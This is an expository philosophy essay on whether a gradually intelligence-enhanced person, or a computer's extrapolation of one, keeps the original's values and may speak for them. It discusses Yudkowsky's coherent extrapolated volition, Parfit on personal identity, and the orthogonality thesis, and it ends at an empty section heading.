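# Gradual increases in intelligence: whether an enhanced person keeps the original's values and may speak for the original

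## The argument from gradual change

Human enhancement means using technology to raise a person's capacities above their present level. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether this would be good for the person enhanced. Enhancing intelligence also raises the questions of whether the person keeps their original values and whether they may speak for the less intelligent person they used to be. The same questions arise when nobody is enhanced and a computer instead works out what a person would want if they were more intelligent.

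Suppose a thirty-year-old woman, Ana, has a treatment every year that slightly improves her memory and reasoning. Each treatment lengthens the list of words she can recall by one per cent, and nobody who knows her would notice the difference from one birthday to the next. After a hundred treatments the list would be about 2.7 times as long, or about 19 times as long if each treatment added three per cent. At 130 she can follow arguments that she could not have followed at thirty.

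The philosopher Bostrom (2008) imagined such a life in more detail in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. The early changes stay within the human range. You concentrate more easily on difficult material, and you are astonished by how many of your beliefs you never checked against the evidence. You still enjoy gossip magazines, though in a different way, and get more out of Proust. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football, you make new friends and set up a local group with them to campaign for political prisoners. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language that has grown out of English and can express thoughts that unenhanced people could not think.

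Bostrom wanted to make it plausible that such a life could be good for the person living it. Ana's case raises three other questions. The first is whether Ana at 130 is the same person as Ana at thirty. This is a question of numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing rather than very similar. Some philosophers tie it to psychological connectedness, the direct mental links, such as memories and intentions, between two stages of a life. The second question is whether she holds the same values, and the third is whether she may speak for her younger self. Suppose that Ana at thirty left instructions that nobody should ever publish her diaries, and that Ana at 130 says to publish them because her younger self would have wanted it had she thought it through.

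Being the same person, having the same values and having the right to speak for someone don't always go together. Someone who converts to a strict religion at forty is still the same person, with a new idea of what matters. A close friend may share all of Ana's values without being Ana, and this doesn't entitle the friend to open her post. The friend lacks standing, an entitlement to decide or speak in someone's name. A doctor can also lack standing, even when right about what is good for a patient.

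Here, a person's values are the things they care about for their own sake and the priority they give to each. Preferences are rankings of particular options, and they depend on both values and beliefs about the options. If Ana stops going to the pub, she may have found company she enjoys more, which changes her preference but not her values. Or she may have come to care less about company than about politics, which is a change in her values, though it would look much the same to her old friends.

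### Fred and the diamond

Preferences can be a poor guide to what someone wants even when their intelligence doesn't change. Yudkowsky (2004) gives a small example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which discusses what goal to give an extremely powerful artificial intelligence and therefore has to explain what it would mean for such a system to help anybody.

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants B. There are several ways to explain what would be wrong with giving him A. He would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box containing the diamond and asked for A only because he guessed wrong. And if he had known where the diamond was,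 he would have asked for B. The rest of the proposal follows this last explanation, in that it is also based on what someone would choose if they were better placed to choose. If Fred wants the diamond for its own sake, learning where it is would change his preference between the boxes but not his value.

In a harder case, the same Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the Freds he might become. Even so, today's Fred has relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with them.

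Extrapolation is working out, without changing a person, what they would want if they knew more or thought better. Yudkowsky uses four phrases to describe the improvement in his formula for the extrapolated volition of humankind.

- The improved people "knew more". This is the diamond case.
- They "thought faster". Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky declares that the phrase also covers thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power, so this is where greater intelligence enters.
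- They "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says that he means to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred in him he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of his volition.
- They "had grown up farther together". The improved Fred has had other people to talk to, and has not reached his conclusions alone in a padded cell.

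The word "coherent" in the title adds a condition that applies when the procedure considers many people. The procedure acts on their extrapolated wishes where these agree and leaves options open where they diverge. For Fred alone, the only question is what he would want.

Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how far the improved Fred has drifted from the real one. Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person and on how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. A short-distance wish is one the person would readily agree with once somebody explained it, such as Fred's wish for box B. A medium-distance wish, such as the wish not to kill Steve, would take extended education and argument to accept but would then seem obvious in retrospect. A long-distance wish is incomprehensible to the present person,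 which is different from being outrageous or annoying. Yudkowsky's example is far-future selves who attach enormous value to cheesecake for no reason that anyone now alive could grasp.

The boundaries depend on more than the wish itself. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would treat Fred's regret over Steve just as they treat his regret over the wrong box, and would count it as short distance.

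He considered all of this provisional. He described his measures of distance, unpredictability and self-contradiction as ad hoc, and expected to replace them. He wrote that the essay was current as of May 2004 and predicted that it would not become badly obsolete until late June. In an update to the same paragraph, he reported that this had taken two days, though he thought the text was still close to right. He had been conflating a sketch of a pleasant world to live in with a starting procedure for asking people what world they want, and had decided that the two needed different designs.

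### Changing a person and computing one

A later account of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. In its example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know.

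The better-informed friend exists only in your model of them, and the actual friend has not changed. Ana's treatments do change her. They are enhancement, a real increase in a person's cognitive capacity, and after a hundred years of them she is an enhanced self, a living woman who can object if someone misdescribes her. Extrapolation produces only a description of an extrapolated self, the hypothetical person whose wishes the computer reports. In both cases, the original is the person as they are before any improvement, real or imagined.

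Asked how a machine would extrapolate what people would think, Yudkowsky answered that it would approximate an idealised version of what would happen if somebody actually upgraded the person's mind: put in new knowledge, had the person sit and think for a year, and looked at their opinions "after growing up for fifty years". He also has the extrapolation proceed in stages. We can't directly ask what the wisest possible Fred would want, because nobody yet knows what to count as wisdom. We can ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then put the next question to that slightly wiser Fred, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the original. Yudkowsky insists that the process must begin "from the foothills of your current self". It looks much like Ana's century, run on a computer.

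### The five premises

People ordinarily let a woman of fifty speak for the woman she was at forty. If each of Ana's treatments disturbs her no more than a year of normal life does, it seems that she may still speak for her original self after the first treatment, the second, and so on to the hundredth. This argument has five premises, reconstructed here from works by several authors, none of which contains the whole argument.

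1. Ordinary ageing preserves a person's values well enough for the later self to speak for the earlier one.
2. A small gain in intelligence changes a person no more than ordinary ageing does.
3. What survives each small step survives the whole series.
4. A self that keeps the original's values may speak for the original.
5. What holds of a self that one really becomes also holds of a self that someone only computes.

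Let S0 stand for Ana at thirty, and S1 to S100 for Ana after each treatment. By premises 1 and 2, each of these keeps the values of the one before it well enough for the purpose. By premise 3, keeping someone's values is transitive: if S1 keeps the values of S0, and S2 keeps those of S1, then S2 keeps those of S0. Applying premise 3 another 98 times shows that S100 keeps the values of S0. Premise 4 then allows Ana at 130 to speak for Ana at thirty and to decide about the diaries. Premise 5 extends the same entitlement to a computed Ana, even if the real Ana never has any treatment.

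Premise 1 draws on an ordinary example from family life. Responsible parents do not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive the child's reasons. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, the philosopher Agar says we give authority to the future adult because we think the adult's desires are better informed and worry that the adult would reject the child's choice. He says this authority depends on the fact that most children want to grow up.

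Bostrom comes closest to premise 2. He argues that we should not hold technological change in a person to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. He mainly compares becoming posthuman, which he defines as having at least one central capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology, to growing up. Growing up gave you far greater cognitive capacities than you had as an infant. If the criteria for remaining the same person are loose, you survived that change and could survive a comparable one that made you posthuman. If they are strict, you might survive neither change, but nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

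Bostrom also lists conditions that would make the case for survival strongest. The person should gain new capacities gradually, without losing old ones, through steps they freely and competently choose, and should still have opportunities to use the old capacities from time to time. They should keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and the change should fit the story they tell about their own life. *31 Laws of Fun* also says that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot integrate the new intelligence.

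*Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) contains a forerunner of premise 3. Walker starts from Aristotle's claim that you cannot wish, for your friend's own sake, that your friend become a god, because your friend would no longer be there to enjoy it. Walker suggests that this claim may be persuasive partly because we picture the change as instantaneous. If the friend instead grew wiser over years or decades, imperceptibly from day to day, the change would seem no stranger than a zygote growing into an adult. On the resulting view, which he calls gradualism, adding too many neurons to your brain at once might end your existence, but adding the same number slowly would not. A human could survive becoming an intermediate being, and that being could survive becoming posthuman. Walker offers gradualism tentatively and only as a view about identity, whereas the reconstruction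 extends it to values.

Brennan (2023) makes a more recent, related argument in *Weak transhumanism*. He uses Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which takes an ability to a level within or just beyond what is now humanly possible, and radical enhancement, which takes it far beyond. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and rejects all radical enhancement. Brennan replies that a society could repeat moderate enhancements, each starting from the norm set by the last, until the total would look radical to anyone who had stayed behind. Ana goes through all of her enhancements herself, but Brennan's series runs across generations, with some enhancements given before birth or in infancy so that no one person goes through a radical change.

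Premise 4 bases what a self may do in another's name on what it values. The reasoning is that if Ana at 130 wants what Ana at thirty wanted, and makes fewer mistakes about how to get it, the younger Ana has little reason to object to the older one acting in her name. The premise is related to theories that define a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would advise, and to theories of what entitles anyone to represent someone else.

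Premise 5 comes from Yudkowsky's remark about fifty years of growing up, which implies that the computed self approximates one the person could have become. Yudkowsky does not draw the argument's conclusion. He wrote that the extrapolated volition of humankind would have no moral authority, and that if it disagreed with him he would not be under the slightest obligation to change his mind.

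## Identity over time and its degrees

Of the three questions about Ana, philosophers have worked longest on whether the woman of 130 is numerically identical with the woman of thirty. A thing can change a good deal and remain numerically the same thing. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a white billiard ball that is painted red looks different but is still the same ball.

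That suggests that Ana changes a great deal but remains Ana throughout. But on some views, certain changes do destroy numerical identity. An artist who repaints his self-portrait until it shows his father has destroyed one painting and made another. Whether a hundred treatments are more like painting the ball or repainting the portrait depends on what makes someone the same person from one year to the next.

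### Memory and the brave officer

In the late seventeenth century, John Locke argued that consciousness makes someone the same person over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), he held that a person today is the person who did something in the past if today's consciousness "can be extended backwards" to that earlier person. Most readers take this to mean remembering the earlier person's thoughts and experiences. Locke did not require the body or soul to be the same. On his view, if someone cut off your little finger and your consciousness went with it, the finger would be you.

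Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with a story about an army officer. A boy of ten steals apples from a neighbour's orchard. At forty, as a brave officer, he captures the enemy's standard and still remembers the theft. At eighty, as a retired general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the theft. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. Identity is transitive, so the general must also be the boy, but he fails Locke's test because he doesn't remember the theft.

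The story is also a small counterexample to premise 3, which says that whatever survives each small step survives the whole series. The officer remembers being the boy, and the general remembers being the officer, but the general does not remember being the boy. Some relations carry over a long series and others do not, so we have to check each one separately. Ana could remember the previous year perfectly well at every age up to 130 and still, at 130, remember nothing of being thirty.

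Reid concluded that a person must be an enduring substance. Philosophers who preferred Locke's approach revised it to require only an overlapping chain of memories. On this view, the general is the same person as the boy because he remembers being an officer who remembered being the boy. Parfit points out that most people over the age of 23 have such a chain reaching back twenty years, because each day they remembered something of the day before.

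Joseph Butler separately objected that I can remember only my own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and can't constitute it. Sydney Shoemaker and Parfit answered with "quasi-memory". I quasi-remember an experience if somebody, not necessarily me, had it and it caused my apparent memory in the right way.

### Connectedness and continuity

For Parfit, memories connect a person psychologically to their earlier self, and so does carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand of these links between a person today and the same person yesterday, or only one.

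One link is too few for identity. If a surgeon gave you another person's memory of walking in Antarctica, you would seem to remember the cold and the deep snow, but you would not have become that person. Parfit concedes that nobody can say precisely how many links are enough, but he proposes a threshold. Two stages are strongly connected if the number of direct links between them, over any day, is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person.

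Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, when he was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on, but he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago. He therefore defines a transitive relation, psychological continuity, as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. In an earlier article, Parfit (1973) defined being "continuous with" someone as a relation that has no degrees.

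Under what Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no different person is also continuous with the earlier one. The condition about causes could be a problem for Ana. A narrow version accepts only normal causes. It allows changes of character that people bring about deliberately, or that come with age or experience, but not radical and unwanted changes produced by tampering directly with the brain. Ana's treatments act directly on her brain, but she wants them and each one is small, so even the narrow version doesn't clearly count against her. Parfit thinks that versions accepting any reliable cause, or any cause at all, are better. He says that an artificial eye would be just as good as seeing if it gave a blind person experiences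 that tracked the objects in front of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much connectedness and continuity can differ. Ana has 1,000 psychological features at thirty that could link her to a later stage, and 1,000 is also the normal number of links over a day. Each treatment destroys five per cent of what remains of the original 1,000, and new features replace the lost ones. The example ignores ordinary forgetting.

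After one treatment Ana has 950 of the original features, and after two she has about 903. After thirteen she has 513, which is still more than half, but after fourteen she has 488, so she is no longer strongly connected to Ana before the first treatment. The two are still continuous, because each stage shares 95 per cent of its features with the next. This remains true after a hundred treatments, when about six of the original features are left.

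The result depends heavily on the rate of loss:

| Original links kept at each treatment | Treatments until fewer than half remain | Original links left after 100 treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

It also depends on whether every link is equally fragile. Suppose that 600 of Ana's features never change, and that each treatment destroys an eighth of what remains of the other 400. The first treatment again destroys 50 features, or five per cent of the total, so an observer who saw only that treatment could not tell the two cases apart. But now the total never falls below 600, and Ana at 130 is strongly connected to Ana at thirty. Even if we know that each change is small, we can therefore predict little about what will be left at the end unless we also know which features the changes affect.

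Weak connectedness can't by itself disqualify the enhanced Ana, though. Parfit's figure of twenty years applies to ordinary adults, and premise 1 implies that a woman of fifty may speak for the woman she was at thirty, even though the two are not strongly connected. If enhancement is worse than ageing, it must be because of which links it breaks or how quickly it breaks them.

### Whether identity is what matters

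Parfit's best-known claim about these relations is that they matter in survival and identity does not. He argues for it by imagining a machine that scans his body on Earth, destroys it, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact Replica out of new matter. Many readers feel that this is just a fast way to travel. In a second version, a new scanner leaves his original body intact but damages its heart. Parfit, with a few days to live, can talk by two-way television to his Replica on Mars, who will live another forty years. The Replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself, so they are clearly two people. Even so, Parfit argues that he should regard having such a Replica as about as good as ordinary survival.

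Dividing a person raises the same problem without a machine. In an earlier article, *Personal Identity*, Parfit borrowed a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a brain and put each half in a new body. Both resulting people have the original's character and apparent memories. They can't both be the original, because they are two different people, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Yet the psychological relations hold between the original and each of them, and it would be odd to say the original failed to survive because those relations hold twice instead of once.

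In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis held that we need not choose between identity and mental continuity and connectedness as what matters in survival, because properly understood the two coincide. This commits him to the surprising view that a very long life can contain more than one person. His example is the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years. Methuselah's mental links fade as everyone's do, but he lives long enough to lose nearly all of them more than once. Lewis sets the limit of connectedness at 137 years for illustration, so stages of Methuselah's life further apart than that do not belong to the same person. About seven such spans would fit end to end into 969 years, but any other 137-year stretch counts equally, so the spans overlap and there is no point at which one person stops and the next begins.

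The more usual psychological theory holds that continuity is enough, so Methuselah is a single person throughout his life. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts the two positions and notes that Lewis accepted an implication of his own, that a body that outlives its connectedness embodies a different person later on. Parfit (1976) argued in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* that identity and the psychological relations can't always coincide, because the relations can hold between one person and several and to any degree, while identity is one-to-one and all-or-nothing.

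Ana's hundred years fall within Lewis's limit of 137. If her links faded only as fast as Methuselah's, Lewis could say that one woman lived through the whole century. If the treatments make them fade faster, the limit comes sooner, and a different person may have replaced Ana well before her 130th birthday. On the usual theory, she is still Ana in every row of the table above, but this offers little reassurance because the answer is the same whether ninety per cent of the original links are left or fewer than one per cent.

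### Slow change and sudden change

Walker suggested that adding neurons slowly might preserve someone whom a sudden addition would destroy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also thinks that pace matters, but for a different reason. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he says that a changing mind is essentially one self if it changes slowly enough that at every stage it models where it came from, where it is and where it is going as parts of one unified self. He calls this solution clear but obviously controversial.

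Ana could easily meet this condition. At every birthday she thinks of last year's woman and next year's as herself, and plans accordingly. But Reid's general could meet it too. He has forgotten the orchard, but his sister may have told him about the apples, and he thinks of the boy who stole them as himself. Because Goertzel's condition concerns how a mind represents its own history, it would hold even if almost nothing of the boy remained in the general except the belief that he had once been that boy. The condition may be a reasonable account of what it is to be one self, but it can't show that the later self still cares about the same things.

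In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Keith Wiley and Randal Koene (2016) deny that a slow change preserves identity better than a fast one. They discuss two imagined ways of moving a mind out of a biological brain. In one, tiny devices replace the neurons a few at a time. In the other, technicians preserve the brain, slice it, scan it and build an artificial one from the data. Many people believe that they would survive the gradual method, but that the scan would kill them and create somebody else.

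Wiley and Koene insert a third procedure between these two, in which devices settle beside all the neurons, learn what each one does, and then take over all at the same moment. They first compare this sudden replacement with scanning, which seems to differ in that it moves the mind to another place. But even a replacement device sits about ten to a hundred microns from its neuron, so every method moves the brain's functions some distance. It would be strange if a person could survive such a short move but not a move across the room.

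Wiley and Koene then compare sudden with gradual replacement. Even a gradual procedure would be fast. To finish in a hundred days, working around the clock, the devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in one day they would have to replace a million every second. Anyone who thinks that a person survives gradual replacement but not sudden replacement must say how fast is too fast. A sharp limit looks arbitrary. If survival instead declined gradually as speed increased, two physically identical brains would contain different proportions of the old person and a new one only because one procedure had taken longer. Wiley and Koene think it simpler to suppose that speed doesn't affect survival.

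This resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute in their case is about whether the two ends differ at all.

This reply depends on a feature that Ana's case lacks. All the procedures Wiley and Koene compare produce the same physical brain and a mind that carries on from the original. Ana at 130 is much more intelligent than Ana at thirty and different in many other ways, and her values may have drifted. Their argument is still relevant to a different comparison, between a woman who became the 130-year-old Ana over a century and one whom surgeons produced from the thirty-year-old overnight.

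By Parfit's definitions, the pace does matter here. In the first row of the table, only six of the original thousand links would survive the operation, and with no stages in between there would be no chain. The woman who woke up would not be Ana, although the woman who got there over a century would be. Wiley and Koene would presumably ask why only one of two women with the same mind should count as Ana. A natural answer is that their minds would differ, because the slow Ana would have a hundred years of memories, including conversations with her friends and chances to refuse the next treatment. Surgeons could give the sudden Ana these memories only by forging them. But both women would have only six links to the thirty-year-old, so the slow method would preserve no extra links for someone who wants to know what the thirty-year-old would have said about her diaries.

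### Changes for the better

Counting links in this way ignores whether the changes are improvements. Max More, a philosopher and the founder of the Extropian school of transhumanism, considered whether that matters in his 1995 dissertation on Parfit's theory. He distinguished deteriorative changes, which weaken or destroy a characteristic without compensation, from augmentative changes, which keep at least some of it and add to it or alter it. In the online text, *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), he concludes that the degree of connectedness depends only on the extent of a change, so becoming wiser does not preserve a person better than an equally large change toward foolishness, though it may seem natural to think so. On his view, a drastic sudden improvement can end a person's existence just as a massive stroke can.

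In practice, More expects improvement to reduce connectedness less, because connectedness depends on how many of the earlier stage's characteristics the later stage still has, and additions don't dilute it. Replacement eyes that see everything the old ones saw, and infrared as well, don't reduce it at all. Eyes that add infrared but see worse at night reduce it a little. Ana could learn nine languages without losing any connection to her earlier self, who spoke one. She does lose connections when a new characteristic excludes an old one, as serenity excludes anger.

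Parfit said little about how much each kind of link should weigh. More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, compares their weights without assigning numbers. He gives memory little weight. If he woke up with Winston Churchill's memories of giving wartime speeches but remained timid and uninterested in politics, he would not be Churchill. Most everyday beliefs count for only slightly more than memories, while dispositions such as generosity or suspicion count for a good deal. Abilities weigh heavily over a short period and less over a long one. Values and the projects people build on them weigh most over a lifetime, because they shape which skills someone acquires, which desires they act on and what they intend to do.

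More applies these weights to an operation that the philosopher Raymond Martin imagined. It would make you stronger, more patient, more generous and more intelligent almost instantly, but the more you improved, the more memories you would lose. Martin thinks that most people would accept, even if it meant ceasing to exist, and that becoming the person we most want to be matters to us more than identity does. More agrees that many people would accept, but thinks that most of them would survive. He argues that losing memories counts only slightly against survival, that gaining abilities doesn't count against it at all, and that nobody would choose an ideal self who had abandoned their values, because "your 'values' are not your values if you would do away with them."

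More also thinks that we may care about a later self more than our degree of connectedness to it would suggest, and that a loss of connectedness need not trouble someone if it brings them closer to their ideal. He contrasts this view with that of Parfit, who seems to care little about later stages of himself to which he is only weakly connected.

If More's weights are right, the argument from gradual change can't use Ana's identity to show that she keeps her values. He makes values the core of what keeps her the same person, so we would have to know whether she had kept them before we could be confident about whether she was still the same person. His argument about Martin's operation also covers only an ideal self whom a person could describe beforehand. At thirty Ana would not choose to become someone who despised honesty, but that preference doesn't determine who she is after seventy or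 a hundred treatments. She chose to be more intelligent, and other changes that came with it may not have been part of her ideal.

In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, Hughes (2013) reports a related doubt from the philosopher Susan Schneider. Transhumanists commonly say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, and survives as long as the pattern does. But the enhancements they describe could alter every part of that pattern, including the values. Schneider wonders whether someone who plans such enhancements is planning for their own good or only for the good of their closest successor. Hughes thinks that the self is an illusion, and that societies will eventually need moral and legal arrangements that don't assume a self exists.

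### Bodies and life stories

Some philosophers reject psychological tests of identity. On the biological view, or animalism, a person is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Each of us was once a fetus and could one day be in a permanent vegetative state, though neither a fetus nor someone in that state has a psychology for us to be connected with. Parfit describes a related physical criterion, which requires only that enough of the brain survives to be the brain of a living person.

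On these views, Ana is the same woman at 130 as long as the treatments improve her living brain rather than replace it, whatever has happened to her memories, character or values. But this does little to support her claim to speak for her younger self. A man who has lost all his former values to dementia is also the same organism, and nobody would ask him what his younger self would have decided about a complicated will. If identity is only bodily continuity, being the same person as the original doesn't guarantee still knowing the original's mind.

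The standard objection to the biological view is the transplant case. If surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body and the patient woke up with your memories and plans, most people would say that you had gone with it. An animalist has to say that you stayed behind in the vegetative body and that the patient is someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the animalist David DeGrazia admits that the case is a difficulty but replies that in the world as we know it, psychological continuity nearly always comes with biological continuity. Ana has both, but a copy in a computer would have only psychological continuity.

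On narrative accounts, identity depends on the story of a person's life, so the test is whether Ana can fit the woman she was at thirty and the hundred treatments into a story that makes sense as hers. This is more demanding than Goertzel's condition if the story has to be accurate and explain why she changed. She could fail if she can say only that she stopped caring about her friends at around the fortieth treatment and has no idea why, which leaves a gap in the story that no bodily test would detect. But a coherent story doesn't establish that her values are the same either, because people can tell one about abandoning everything they once believed in, as many converts do.

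### A self that is not the original

The extrapolated Ana is only a computer's description, with no body or brain, and she does badly on nearly all of these tests. Even if her psychology were continuous with Ana's, the original woman is still alive and continuous with her own past, so the description would not also count as Ana under the Psychological Criterion. Parfit's Replica on Mars is in the same position while the man on Earth is still living. Premise 5 therefore can't rest on the claim that a computed self is numerically identical with the person it describes.

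The extrapolated Ana's opinion about the diaries might deserve a hearing even if she is not the same person as Ana. Parfit on Earth will die before he finishes the book he is writing, but the Replica has all his drafts and intentions, and Parfit admits that the Replica could finish it as well as he could. Anyone who wanted to know how the last chapter should go would be foolish to ignore the Replica's opinion just because he is somebody else. The extrapolated Ana's position is weaker in one respect, because the Replica starts out with exactly the same mind as the author, while she is designed to know more and think better than Ana does. Her opinion is useful evidence of what Ana wants only if she still cares about what Ana cares about.

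## What it is to keep the same values

At thirty, Ana values honesty for its own sake and puts it ahead of sparing people's feelings. When her brother asks what she thinks of his paintings, she tells him they are bad. After she has had forty treatments, he asks again, and she praises his use of colour and says nothing about the rest.

Her friends can't tell from this answer what has happened to her values. Perhaps she has discovered that her brother hears "bad" as "you should give up", which she never believed. In that case the new answer gives him a truer idea of her opinion than the old one, and her choice has changed but her values haven't. Perhaps she still cares about honesty but now cares more about his happiness, so her priorities have changed. Or her concept of honesty may have changed: she used to think it dishonest to hold back an opinion, and now thinks only leaving someone with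 a false belief is dishonest. She may even have stopped caring about honesty for its own sake, and now tells the truth only when lying would be bad for her.

Her friends might never notice that last change. If people usually find out when Ana lies, an Ana who cares only about her reputation will give much the same answers as one who cares about honesty. So a person's values can change while their choices stay much the same, and the reverse can happen too. Ana keeps her values when she merely learns how her brother hears the word, but not when she reorders them or drops one. The change of concept is harder to classify.

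In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) writes that a society's values can change because new ones arise, because people come to understand an old one differently, because its relative importance shifts, or because more or fewer people hold it. He contrasts this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that everyone has the same ten basic values and only their order of importance can change. On Schwartz's theory, Ana at 130 would still hold every basic value she held at thirty, though one that had fallen to the bottom of her list might have little effect on what she did.

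New information can also make an existing value relevant to a decision. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of wind turbines, whose designers now consider people's health because experience showed how turbines affect it. The designers may care no more about health in general than they did before.

Some evidence suggests that people with similar values can act on them differently. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered, using a set of 23 that included honesty. The behaviours people mentioned differed between the countries, although earlier surveys had found that country explains only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how important people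 consider each value. In a second study, 677 participants could usually match a behaviour to its value even when only people from another country had mentioned that behaviour. These studies compared different people and did not follow anyone over time, but they suggest that a change in Ana's behaviour would be weak evidence that her values had changed.

### A goal in a slot

It would be easy to check whether some imaginary minds had kept the same values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a robot called Clippy that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers wrote this goal into one part of its design, a "utility function slot". (A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.) Clippy makes paperclips because of what is in the slot, so anyone can read its goal there. If engineers gave Clippy more knowledge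 and better reasoning but left the slot alone, it would have the same goal and be better at achieving it.

Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, though he allows that some people may dispute this. Our beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so a treatment aimed at one may alter another. Ana may have been honest at thirty partly because she had a poor memory. She found it hard to keep track of lies and came to dislike telling them. If a treatment improves her memory and the dislike fades, it isn't obvious whether she has lost part of a value or only an obstacle to lying.

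In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor similarly suggests that even the parts of the brain that seem to store values may hold a mixture of built-in values and lessons from experience. People can also change their minds about which of their values are basic while behaving much as before. Someone may say that they help others for selfish reasons, and later that they look after themselves in order to help others. It is hard to tell which is true, because most of what they do would serve either aim.

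This is a problem for extrapolation. Carlsmith examines the theory that what is valuable for you is whatever a suitably improved version of you would value. On that theory, telling the computer to improve Ana without changing her values is circular, because her values are whatever the improved Ana would have. We can avoid the circularity by defining Ana's values as what she already cares about, however untidy that is. The extrapolated Ana can then keep or lose those values, but they aren't all recorded in one place.

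### Orthogonality

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. On this view, a very intelligent machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis might seem to show that intelligence can rise without affecting values.

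But the thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not what happens to an agent as its intelligence rises. People of nearly any height can have nearly any hair colour, yet many blond children have brown hair by the time they are tall. Similarly, an extremely intelligent woman with all of thirty-year-old Ana's values may be possible, but a hundred treatments may still give Ana different values.

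Bostrom notes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. He also suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motivations and keep some of them after enhancement. But he warns that copying the brain or enhancing the copy could easily corrupt the copy's values, depending on how the procedure works.

A reader commenting on *General purpose intelligence* proposes an "Upscalability thesis" that comes closer to what Ana would need: if an agent with a certain goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. This would guarantee that a suitable enhanced Ana could exist, but not that any particular treatment would produce her. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom's defence of orthogonality relies partly on the supposition that a superintelligent machine *could*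 have stable final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objects that people who use the paperclip maximiser to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values often assume, without argument, that such a simple goal would survive unlimited reflection.

Bostrom gives a better argument for stability in the same paper. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Ana at thirty could reason this way and refuse any treatment that threatened her honesty, but she would need to know which treatments threatened it and what her values were. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. He also lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change its goals, for instance to make itself trustworthy to others or to become more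 compassionate.

Taylor goes further and argues that greater intelligence usually changes an agent's values, though it doesn't make all agents' values converge. She rejects a stronger form of orthogonality, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself requires. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents come to share the same final goals as they become more intelligent. If that view were true, Ana at 130 might agree with every other highly enhanced person, and we could learn nothing about the younger Ana in particular from her opinion.

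One of her reasons is that people who think hard tend to notice when they treat similar things differently, and adjust their values to remove the difference. Someone who refuses small favourable bets may work out what the same attitude would imply for larger ones, and decide that they have been too cautious. Taylor observes that people who have thought more about such questions accept these revisions more often. However, people who already like tidy principles may be the most inclined to think about such questions, so this doesn't show that thinking causes the revisions. The cautious person also may not have changed a value, but only discovered what they were giving up by being cautious.

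### Correcting a mistake or changing a value

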